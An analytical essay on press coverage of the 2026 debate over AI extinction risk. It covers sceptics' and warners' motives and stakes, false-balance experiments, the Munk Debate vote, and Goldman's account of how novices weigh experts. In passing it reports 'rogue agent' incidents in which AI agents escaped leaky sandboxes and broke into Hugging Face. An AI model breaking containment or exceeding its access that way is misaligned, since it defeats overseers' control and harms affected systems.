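Six of the ten questioned the motives behind the warnings. Four treated control as a manageable problem, three argued from priority, three argued from timing or capability, and only Ball objected to the method behind the probabilities. These ten are an illustration, not a sample, and the order could easily change. LeCun counts under motive because he thinks people in AI safety have an agenda, although he also thinks the warnings are terrible marketing. If he and Ball were not counted under motive, it would tie with control at four each.

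Sceptics also differ on whether the warnings are sincere. Eisman accused the companies of inventing a crisis. Ball wrote in September that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, and by October he argued that the technology companies had come to believe their own myth. A reporter who summarised both men as saying that the warnings are hype would omit that Eisman was alleging a lie and Ball a sincere mistake.

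Half of the ten also compared some part of the case for extinction with science fiction. Ng and LeCun used the term itself, Marx mentioned a blockbuster film and Eisman the *Terminator* series, while Marcus praised a book by two people who warn about AI as entertaining science fiction. The comparison is quotable because everybody understands it at once, but readers learn from it only what a claim resembles. Speakers with room to explain, which a television clip rarely gives them, usually add a reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker had room when he replied to a challenge to debate with an open letter. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, one of Pinker's four arguments was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others.

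### Labels for sceptics and warners

*Fortune* has called LeCun a "godfather" of AI for years. In June 2023 the magazine used the label in a headline that contrasted worried chief executives with LeCun's dismissal of the threat (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In May 2026 it gave the same label to Yoshua Bengio, who was saying that hyperintelligent machines could cause human extinction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). The label means that both men helped to invent the technology, so it doesn't help readers choose between them.

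LeCun's reputation helps to explain why journalists call him. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) introduced him as one of the few people who can credibly tell the industry's most powerful executives to be quiet. Journalists have given Marcus grand labels too. The Star ran an AFP story based on an interview with him under the headline *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

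News articles can also misreport which side a well-known researcher is on. NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* lists LeCun, the most quoted sceptic of AI risk, with Hinton and Bengio among pioneers who have appealed for tighter guardrails on AI.

Writers described Coxon's credentials differently depending on their opinion of his message. Italiano (2026) called him a top researcher in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, whereas Ball called him a junior researcher. Tenbarge wrote that he had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or at most a few months. Marcus complained that people were spreading lies about this, and pointed out that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, including more than two on a technical team at OpenAI. The two figures are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would take Coxon for a beginner.

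Marcus deserves credit for correcting the record in favour of someone whose conclusion he rejects. Talking Points Memo quoted an early reaction from Marcus, who thought Coxon was exaggerating but found his account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". It concluded that nobody should laugh the warning off. Hamiel, by contrast, recommended Marcus's next post while dismissing the warning altogether. Marcus had written things that supported each of them, so reading him directly is a better way to learn his views than relying on people who cite him.

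### One interview in five versions

Forlini published her interview with LeCun in *Fortune* on 1 October. Three weeks earlier, she had also criticised the other side, complaining in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about the danger.

Her interview presented LeCun as a "godfather" of AI and a Turing laureate who had recently started AMI Labs. He called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" and blamed leaky sandboxes for the summer's incidents. Other sites were retelling the interview within a day or so.

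| Account | Language | Label | Insult | Reasons | AMI Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forlini | English | "Godfather", Turing laureate | "Deluded", "crazy" | Leaky sandboxes, poor oversight | Named |
| Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'* | English | Turing laureate | Both words | Leaky sandboxes, poor oversight | Named, with its technology |
| De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* | Italian | Deep-learning pioneer, Turing laureate | Both words | Leaky sandboxes, danger of regulatory capture | Named, with its technology |
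| El Destape | Spanish | Historic figure in AI, Turing laureate | Both words | Poor isolation, danger of regulatory capture | Missing |
| *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* | French | Former chief AI scientist at Meta, Turing laureate | Softened | Faith in engineering and open source | Named |

The coverage included LeCun's reasons as well as his insult. The English, Italian and Argentine writers all explained that he blamed the incidents on badly isolated systems. The French site Developpez.com softened the insult, writing that Amodei "se fait des illusions" (roughly, "is fooling himself"). It also presented the quarrel as a clash between two visions of the industry, with LeCun as the champion of open-source AI.

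LeCun's "zero concerns" was the most distorted quote, starting with the headline in *Fortune*, which applied it to human extinction. In the article, he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, and says separately that he is not worried "at all" about extinction. Constantin and De Agostini reported this correctly. Blanco (2026), in *Yann LeCun llama 'deluded' y 'crazy' a Dario Amodei*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, followed the headline and applied the phrase to existential risk.

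The mistake hardly misrepresents LeCun's view of extinction, but it hides his more surprising statement that he has no concerns about incidents he himself blames on "horribly designed" safeguards. Blanco's Spanish summary also turned LeCun's remark that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity into a charge against Anthropic in particular.

El Destape's omission of AMI Labs also mattered. El Destape reported that LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. It did not tell readers that LeCun runs AMI Labs, one of those new competitors. De Agostini reported the same argument and mentioned the company a paragraph later.

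LeCun gave another reason at an industrial AI event in Seoul on 12 October. Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports him saying that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, with proper standards, developing it is safer than building a jet. He also said that robots will need a completely new kind of AI that can predict what comes next, which is close to what his company, AMI Labs, is developing. Park identifies him as the company's chairman but does not mention the connection.

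### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University, according to a biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. The company works on world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and LeCun expects them to replace large language models as the main approach to AI. He gains if investors come to see language models as a dead end. He could lose if governments respond to warnings about AI risk with rules that a young company cannot afford to follow.

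However, LeCun was already calling the threat ridiculous in 2023, when he worked for Meta and did not yet have his own company. Meta also had reasons to dislike alarm about AI, so he has had something at stake throughout this debate, but his view stayed the same when he moved.

In May 2026 LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives, because they have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) mentioned his own post at AMI Labs. The next day *Fortune* covered the interview in Angelo (2026), *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, which repeated the remark about vested interests and described LeCun as Meta's former AI chief without mentioning AMI Labs.

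Asianet Newsable was similarly one-sided. It gave Eisman several sentences to explain how regulation could help the largest AI companies, but left out how a slowdown might affect Nvidia's chip sales or Meta's plans. Readers can probably work out the omitted point themselves, since Huang is widely known to run Nvidia, but they would find it harder to guess what an investor like Eisman owns.

Huang and Zuckerberg have the most obvious commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown, but the executives who warn about AI share some of their interests. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Altman and Musk joined Huang and Zuckerberg at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the American government promoted a hands-off approach to regulation. TechCentral.ie quotes Reuters' judgement that the biggest AI companies want less regulation, or to help write it. Altman's attendance does not prove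 that he agreed with the meeting's aims. Still, anyone who shares Eisman's view that the companies are frightening people in order to get regulated has to explain why the companies also resist regulation.

Professors and writers have less money at stake. Bender teaches at the University of Washington. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna open their book by calling AI a con that lines certain people's pockets, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). The front page of Marcus's newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, advertises more than 123,000 subscribers. He has testified to the US Senate and written a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, which he discussed with Hoffmann for a computing magazine. He also writes for *Fortune*, where his author page, *Gary Marcus*, lists an April 2026 article on why AI will not take people's jobs yet.

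None of them loses a salary if AI turns out to be dangerous. But a critic's subscribers expect criticism, so a writer who publicly changed their mind could lose readers. The same applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a bestseller warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

Amodei has money at stake too, because Anthropic plans to sell shares on the stock market. Alarm about AI may help the sale by persuading investors that the product is powerful, or it may hurt the sale by bringing restrictions that reduce profits. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) accepts that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but argues that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

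Employees who hold shares face the same question. Drake Thomas of Anthropic had spoken of burning his equity to the ground if that would help, and Zeteo asked whether he would do so once the sale brought in billions. According to NDTV, Leopold Aschenbrenner turned down almost $1 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 because he would not sign an agreement that restricted what he could say about the company. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, but he may also have had a grievance, because OpenAI had dismissed him over an alleged leak, on grounds that he disputes.

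Charitable funding creates another interest. Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, but he doesn't show how he reached the figure. Organisations that depend on such grants would struggle if their donors stopped believing in the risk. Some donors also have personal ties to AI companies. Forlini notes that Holden Karnofsky co-founded the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. LeCun treats these ties as proof that Dario is a committed effective altruist, which Dario denies.

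Bengio has a different interest. He leads LawZero, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI under a board that includes prominent outsiders, as Fortune (2026) reported. LawZero would have less purpose if ordinary AI were already safe. Like LeCun, Bengio has staked his reputation on a technical alternative to the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic are building. The two have reached opposite conclusions about extinction, so readers cannot infer a scientist's view of the risk from the fact that he offers an alternative.

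### What Bender and Marcus say is wrong with the coverage

Ball reports that Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball thinks most of the coverage assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Bender and Inie had already complained in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that the media let companies choose the vocabulary, including terms such as "reasoning" that make software sound human. In November Bender told El Español that journalists allow only two positions, that the supermachines are good or that they are bad.

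The autumn's coverage partly supports her view. Zeteo's pair of essays treated the issue as having two sides, which puts Bender in the same group as Huang, although she thinks his industry is selling a fantasy. But the coverage also included other positions. Talking Points Memo doubted the probabilities but took the warning seriously, and Samrat X and Sharma distrusted the people giving the warning without dismissing it. Bender herself is also in the news partly because she is a critic. El Español introduced her as one of the technology's greatest critics, which is presumably why it wanted to talk to her.

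She made the same argument about motives after the American elections in November. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) is an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, her podcast with Hanna. Its description accuses leading Democrats of moving closer to "AI safety" grifters even though voters had rejected the industry's boosters.

Marcus has a simpler complaint, which is that some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculation, some lay within his experience and some outside it, and the media "too rarely distinguishes" between them. Coxon had heard colleagues express fear, so he could report that from experience, but not how AI might kill everyone. When CNN asked him to describe the route to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident, which anyone could have read about in the newspapers. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had.

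The same distinction applies to the sceptics. LeCun can speak with authority about how neural networks learn, and others share his criticism of the sandboxes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cited by Ball, said that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and left the agents a route to the internet. But when LeCun says that Amodei is secretly devoted to effective altruism, he is guessing about another man's beliefs. Ng said that the companies' purposes were "probably" the same as in earlier waves of publicity, while Eisman said without qualification that they were nervous.

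This is a problem for the most common argument among the ten, which was about motive. Of everyone in this episode, Coxon and his former colleagues were best placed to judge whether people at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their own warnings, because that depends on what those people say and think in private. Coxon and his former colleagues may still be wrong about extinction, or have interests of their own. But an outsider who is asked whether the warnings are sincere will usually be guessing, and the interviewer ought to ask what the guess is based on.

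### The limits of one episode

Several of the retellings included both LeCun's company and his reasons, which disproves the claims that the press never mentions the company and that it reports only his insults. But one episode is not enough to establish how often journalists leave out a speaker's interests. The ten speakers are famous enough for a search to find them easily, and the articles that quote them may differ from the hundreds that quote someone else. The story was also unusual, because the warning came from inside the companies and their heads partly agreed with it.

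It also can't show why any one person was in the news. *Fortune* may have gone to LeCun because it needed a famous scientist who disagreed with Amodei, or because he had a new company to talk about. Either reason would have produced much the same article.

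## Experiments on how audiences respond to dissenting experts

A dissenter quoted in the press, as LeCun was in *Fortune*, might change what readers believe about AI, or only what they think other experts believe. Researchers have tested both effects, mostly with topics such as vaccines and climate change, where they knew which side most experts were on.

### Balanced articles about vaccines

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles. Some read claims both for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Others read only the claims against it, only the claims for it, or something unrelated. People who read both sets of claims were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

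When an article gives one claim on each side and leaves out how many scientists hold each view, readers can reasonably conclude that scientists disagree. The balanced article also included claims that the link exists, which may have persuaded some readers directly.

Other early results were less consistent, according to the review in Koehler's *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Corbett and Durfee found that citing studies with opposite results changed readers' views of how certain the science was, but that a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of articles that agreed or disagreed. Disagreement made one topic seem more uncertain and another less uncertain.

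### Koehler's readers had the true numbers

Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether opposing comments mislead people who already know how many experts take each side. His first three experiments used film critics. American participants saw the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each of ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five that got mixed reviews. They estimated each film's score out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews. Some also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative one, both labelled as such.

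Those two lines should have made almost no difference, because the table already counted both reviews. Koehler tested this by measuring how clearly each person separated the good films from the mediocre ones. He put each person's ten ratings on a common scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, then compared the two sets of films. In all three experiments, people who had read the opposing lines separated the films less clearly than people who saw only the table. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

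The differences look smaller in points out of 100. In the first experiment, people who saw only the table rated the good films 35.4 points above the mediocre ones, compared with 34.3 points for people who also read the comments. In the second, the gap barely changed (33.2 against 32.8), which suggests that the comments mostly made people's ratings of similar films more erratic. The third experiment had the largest effect, with the gap falling from 35.1 to 30.5. Participants in that experiment had to rate each excerpt before rating the film, so they could not skip the comments. Koehler suspects that the effect could be stronger in ordinary news, where a lively quote may get more attention than a statistic.

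He excluded 56 of the 796 participants because they failed an attention check or rated the good films about the same as the others. The second rule may have removed the people whom the comments confused most, in which case the true effect is larger.

The third experiment also included people who read two moderate excerpts instead of two extreme, opposing ones. Koehler asked everyone how much the critics had agreed in general. The average rating was 2.53 among people who read opposing excerpts, 3.63 among those who saw only the table, and 4.48 among those who read moderate excerpts. A journalist who quotes two like-minded experts may therefore make experts seem to agree more than they do. However, some participants may have been describing only the excerpts they had just read.

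Koehler's last experiment used four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with the panel's actual vote. Some also read one comment from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panel members gave the same answer |
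|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

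The last column is calculated from the others. Two members give the same answer if both agree, both are uncertain or both disagree, so the chance of this is the sum of the three squared shares. For the carbon tax, that is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.87.

The pair of comments made participants see less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi prices, where nearly all the economists were on one side, but had little effect on the two statements that divided the panel. This difference was statistically clear (p = 0.001) but modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. On the statements with strong agreement, participants who read the comments were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. One of the dissenters had even conceded that flexible taxi prices were "probably a good policy".

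Koehler measured perceived agreement with three questions. The distortion was clearest when people rated the amount of agreement from 1 to 7. It was weaker, though still significant, when they estimated the chance that two randomly chosen experts would share an opinion. When they predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). The last question is the easiest to answer from the table, since 93% of 20 is about 19. People may have used the table when asked for a number, while the comments shaped their general impression. The differences between questions could also be due to chance.

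The only effect of comment order was on participants' readiness to base policy on the economists' views, which averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the dissenter's did. Order made no significant difference to perceived agreement, so it would be rash to draw strong conclusions from this result.

Koehler offers several explanations for the main finding. Readers may forget that someone went looking for the dissenting comment, and so give it too much weight. Seeing two sides may make them think experts are evenly split. Or the disagreement itself may leave them with a general sense of uncertainty. His experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but he suggests how others could. For instance, if readers are imagining an even split, quoting experts in proportion to their numbers should reduce the effect.

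### Telling readers where most experts stand

Koehler's result casts doubt on a popular remedy, "weight of evidence" reporting, in which journalists quote both sides but also say where most experts stand. Imundo and Rapp's results on climate change were more encouraging. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that they found balanced coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. But the university's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that participants gave less weight to those who deny climate change when they read a statement that emphasised the consensus.

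The two findings are compatible, because a statement about the consensus can help a good deal and still leave some distortion. Koehler gave the numbers to all his participants, so he could not measure how much worse people would have done without them.

It may also affect what people believe about the subject itself. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) reports an experiment in which 163 American adults saw messages about the medical consensus on vaccines and 43 did not. People who saw the messages gave higher estimates of scientific agreement (89.8 on average, against 83.9) and believed less strongly in a link with autism (2.15 against 3.07). They also saw less risk in vaccines and supported them more. Judging from the published standard errors, the differences ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard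 deviations, but they are imprecise because the comparison group had only 43 people. The experiment tested consensus messages on their own, so it cannot show how well they would counteract a dissenter in the same article.

The way numbers are presented also seems to matter. Koehler cites an experiment by Dixon, McKeever and colleagues in which numbers did more to offset false balance about vaccines when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. The photograph may help because readers would otherwise be weighing a bare percentage against a quote from a person.

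### Credentials and financial interests

Calling LeCun a "godfather" of AI may matter less to readers than journalists presumably think. Imundo and Rapp found the same pattern whatever the source of the contrarian view, Northwestern University reports. If that holds generally, readers do not reliably protect themselves by discounting poorly qualified dissenters. However, a climate contrarian is rarely a founder of climate science, whereas LeCun helped to invent the technology he is talking about.

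Koehler thought that in complex or unfamiliar fields, people might rely more on credentials and dismiss a small minority of dissenters more readily, or they might take any visible disagreement as a sign that experts have reached no consensus. His data cannot settle this, because he removed the names from the film reviews and showed the economists as anonymous silhouettes.

None of these experiments shows how readers respond when they learn about an expert's financial interests. Only some retellings of LeCun's interview mentioned AMI Labs, and it is unclear from these results whether that changed how much readers trusted him. Disclosure could lower trust by suggesting a motive, or raise it because running an AI company sounds like a qualification.

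A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could show all participants the same quote from LeCun, adding the "godfather" label for a random half and, in a separate random assignment, naming his company for half. They could then ask participants what they believe about extinction from AI and how much they trust him. They should do the same with a quote from Bengio and his affiliation with LawZero. If disclosing affiliations reduced trust in both men equally, it would make readers more suspicious without helping them decide which man to believe.

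### From vaccines to AI

Whether these findings apply to AI depends on how experts divide over the claim being reported. Opposing comments misled Koehler's participants when 86% or 93% of the economists agreed, but had little effect when about 40% agreed. If AI researchers are split over whether catastrophe is a serious possibility, an article that quotes one person from each side should not badly mislead readers about the amount of disagreement. But if nearly all of them reject a stronger claim, such as that extinction by 2030 is certain or that the risk is exactly zero, quoting a single defender would make that claim look better supported than it is.

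Opinions about AI risk also come in degrees, unlike the yes-or-no question of whether vaccines cause autism. An article that pairs someone who expects disaster with someone who is unworried leaves out everyone in between. In Koehler's two divisive examples, 35% and 27% of the economists were uncertain, but no comment represented their view. He did not ask participants how large they thought that group was, so his results may miss the kind of distortion most likely in coverage of AI.

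Weight-of-evidence reporting would also be harder for AI than for climate change. A climate reporter can write that about 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, but an AI reporter must first decide who counts as an expert. Even on established topics, the effects of communicating doubt are hard to predict. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) called earlier findings inconsistent, then reported their own experiment with 2,247 Americans.

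One experiment on AI risk tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. This question is relevant to the argument from priority, but not to the effect of quoting a sceptic.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates, a Toronto series, provided a rough test with a debate on AI on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The audience voted before and after the debate.

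Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the audience at the Munk Debate initially supported the motion by 67% to 33%, and that 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The video of the debate ends with a vote of 61% to 39%, but the organisers later published 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics, while *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts their gain at four points. The two final counts differ by three points, as much as the official swing.

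The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt, who openly sides with those who warn of AI risk, points out that nobody outside the organising team knows how many replied. A difference in reply rates could produce the official result by itself. If nobody changed their mind, but half of the sceptics in the audience replied and only 44% of the others did, support for the motion would still appear to fall from 67% to 64%.

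Even with a perfect count, a three-point swing would be hard to interpret. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that was the net change. The swing would also have been three points if 20% of the audience had switched to the sceptics and 17% had switched the other way. Based on the totals alone, the share who changed their minds could be anything from 3% to 69%.

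The side that starts ahead also has more supporters to lose. If the same fraction *f* of each camp switches, support for the motion falls from 67% to 67 − 67*f* + 33*f*, or 67 − 34*f*. A three-point fall requires only about 9% of each camp to switch. The sceptics could therefore have won the debate without being more persuasive than their opponents.

The people in the hall were not typical of the public either. The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, and people who buy tickets to a debate about AI are probably more interested in the subject than most. They also heard each side at length, while a newspaper reader may get two sentences from a sceptic near the end of an article. The motion gave no probability, so two people who both put the risk at 2% could have voted differently.

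The vote also counted the two sceptics as one side, although they disagreed with each other. According to von Wendt, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and argued that engineers would keep it under control, whereas Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. Von Wendt speculates that her firmer dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on stage. One commenter on his post thought the sceptics had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because the sceptics had told them nothing new.

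## How a non-expert can choose between experts

Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Most people who read about their disagreement cannot check either man's reasoning, so they have to decide how far to trust each of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He thought they sometimes can, though the philosopher John Hardwig had called a novice's trust in experts blind. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence novices might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other outside assessments, interests and biases, and past record.

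Goldman's definition of an expert is hard to apply to AI risk. In his strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out true answers to new ones. In a weaker sense, they know the evidence and what other researchers think of it, even if their own conclusions are wrong. Hinton and LeCun both qualify in the weaker sense, at least on how AI systems learn. Nobody has yet shown that anyone is an expert in the strong sense on the risk of human extinction from AI.

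### Judging an argument from outside

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it and exoteric if a novice can. LeCun's claim that robots will need a completely new kind of AI is esoteric, whereas anyone can find out whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Arguments about extinction depend heavily on esoteric statements, so a reader may understand every word of such an argument and still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

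A novice can also watch how the two sides argue. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers back, Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. He is warier of quick, fluent replies, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing much.

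A reader can't apply this test to a news story that gives each side two sentences, but can apply it to longer texts. For example, a reader can test Marcus's complaint that nobody has properly explained how AI would kill everyone by looking for attempts to explain it by people who warn of extinction, and then for his response to them. Silence is hard to interpret, though, since an expert may ignore an objection because it is too strong, too weak, or one of too many to answer. A novice may also mistake an irrelevant reply for a good one, because recognising a rebuttal can take expertise.

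### What one quoted dissenter tells a reader

Novices can also ask what other experts think, but newspapers are a poor guide to this because reporters choose whom to quote. Suppose there are 1,000 experts on some claim, and each has a 5% chance of denying it if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. About 50 of them would deny the claim if it were true and about 600 if it were false, so a reporter could find one to quote in either case.

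The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one possibility over another. Here it is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind, and a ratio below 1 means it favours the claim.

| What a reader learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio in favour of falsity |
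|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, chosen at random, denies it | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| A reporter who kept looking found a denier | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| A reporter who would have stopped after ten calls found a denier | 40% | Almost 100% | 2.5 |
| Exactly two of ten random experts deny it | 7.5% | 1.1% | 0.14 |
| Exactly four of ten random experts deny it | 0.1% | 11% | 115 |

A reporter determined to find one denier will succeed whether there are 50 or 600, so the quotation is almost no evidence about the claim. Four deniers among ten experts chosen at random are much stronger evidence against it. Each denier multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and each of the other six experts multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Together they multiply the odds by 12⁴ × (0.40/0.95)⁶, or about 115. Someone who thought the claim 90% likely to be true should now think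 it about 93% likely to be false.

Four deniers out of ten experts is still a minority. But even three would suggest the claim is false, by about 4 to 1, while two would suggest it is true, by about 7 to 1. The size of the majority matters less than how the split compares with what one would expect if the claim were true.

These ratios also depend on how much more likely experts are to deny a false claim than a true one. If 45% of experts would deny a true claim and 55% a false one, finding four deniers among ten experts would slightly favour the claim, with a ratio of 0.67. Nobody knows the corresponding percentages for AI catastrophe, so even a perfect survey of experts would be hard to convert into a probability.

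The same reasoning applies to warnings. A television producer who wants someone from an AI company to predict extinction can probably find one. Coxon came forward without being asked, but when companies have thousands of employees, someone may eventually resign in alarm even if the danger is small. A quotation can still be valuable for the facts or reasons it contains, and readers should judge those separately from the fact that somebody holds the view.

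### When a second sceptic adds little

People who find one dissenter unconvincing may take more notice of two. Goldman shows when they should not. Call the two dissenters X and Y. The ratio for both of their denials is the product of two fractions:

P(X denies | false) / P(X denies | true) × P(Y denies | X denies, false) / P(Y denies | X denies, true)

If Y is a devoted follower who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y has an 80% chance of agreeing with X whether X is right or wrong, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which also equals 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

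With the invented numbers, one randomly chosen denier has a ratio of 12, and two who judge independently have a combined ratio of 144. But suppose Y copies X 80% of the time and judges independently the other 20%. If X denies the claim, the chance that Y also denies it is 92% if the claim is false (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) and 81% if it is true (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05). The two denials then have a combined ratio of only 13.6.

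The many retellings of LeCun's *Fortune* interview are an extreme case, since they all repeat one man's opinion. People who warn of AI risk also influence each other. Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe more credible by backing it, because they could have contradicted him from their own experience. Their agreement is weaker evidence about extinction itself if all three drew on the same internal discussions.

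Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add support for a conclusion. The second expert might reach the conclusion separately, for example through a different experiment, or might hear the first expert's reasons, look for flaws and find none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman thought this too generous, because people in the same field often learn from the same person.

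In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects the principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. He thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If people with good judgement choose to follow someone, their choice is some evidence of that person's reliability, even if they later repeat everything they hear. A scientist's large following therefore deserves some weight, but mostly as a sign of reputation, and readers should count it only once.

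Goldman points out that credentials are another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider important. Credentials can help a non-expert tell a researcher from an impostor, but not choose between Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award. No university awards a credential for knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Credentials can also mislead when a whole profession knows less than it claims. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who accused mental health professionals of this.

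### How to weigh a stake

Goldman says that a novice who has no other evidence may prefer an unbiased expert to a biased one. A stake in the outcome can distort what people say even if they are sincere. He cites research by Friedberg and colleagues on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to pay for studies of their more promising drugs.

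A speaker's stake in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence to the extent that they would probably have said the same thing whatever the truth. It does not show that the statement is false. The table compares the neutral experts from the earlier example with two invented groups who would profit if the public rejected the claim. Experts in the first group accept the claim only on very strong evidence. In the second group, half deny it automatically and half judge it as neutral experts would.

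| Expert | Denies if the claim is true | Denies if it is false | Weight of a denial (for falsity) | Weight of an endorsement (for truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 60% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Hard to convince | 70% | 98% | 1.4 | 15 |
| From the group in which half always deny | 52.5% | 80% | 1.5 | 2.4 |

In both groups, the stake removes most of the value of a denial. Its effect on an endorsement, which goes against the speaker's interest, depends on how the stake works. If it makes people hard to convince, an endorsement has a ratio of 15, because it would take strong evidence to get one. If it instead makes half of the group deny the claim automatically, an endorsement from the other half is worth the same as a neutral expert's. A statement against interest therefore never needs to be discounted for bias, and it is worth more if the speaker had to overcome a reluctance to believe it.

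This rule applies equally to both sides. Huang, who sells chips to AI companies, would probably oppose a slowdown whether or not AI was dangerous, so his reassurance is weak evidence. A warning from an organisation that raises money to prevent extinction is weak evidence for the same reason. We would learn more if Huang called for a slowdown, or if Yudkowsky said the danger was small. Marcus spoke against his own interest, to a small degree, when he defended Coxon's work history.

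The rule is harder to apply to Amodei, whose warnings could help or hurt Anthropic's planned share sale. Readers who cannot tell which effect is larger do not know whether to discount what he says or give it extra weight. A personal sacrifice such as Aschenbrenner's does not settle the matter either, because people can sincerely believe something for bad reasons.

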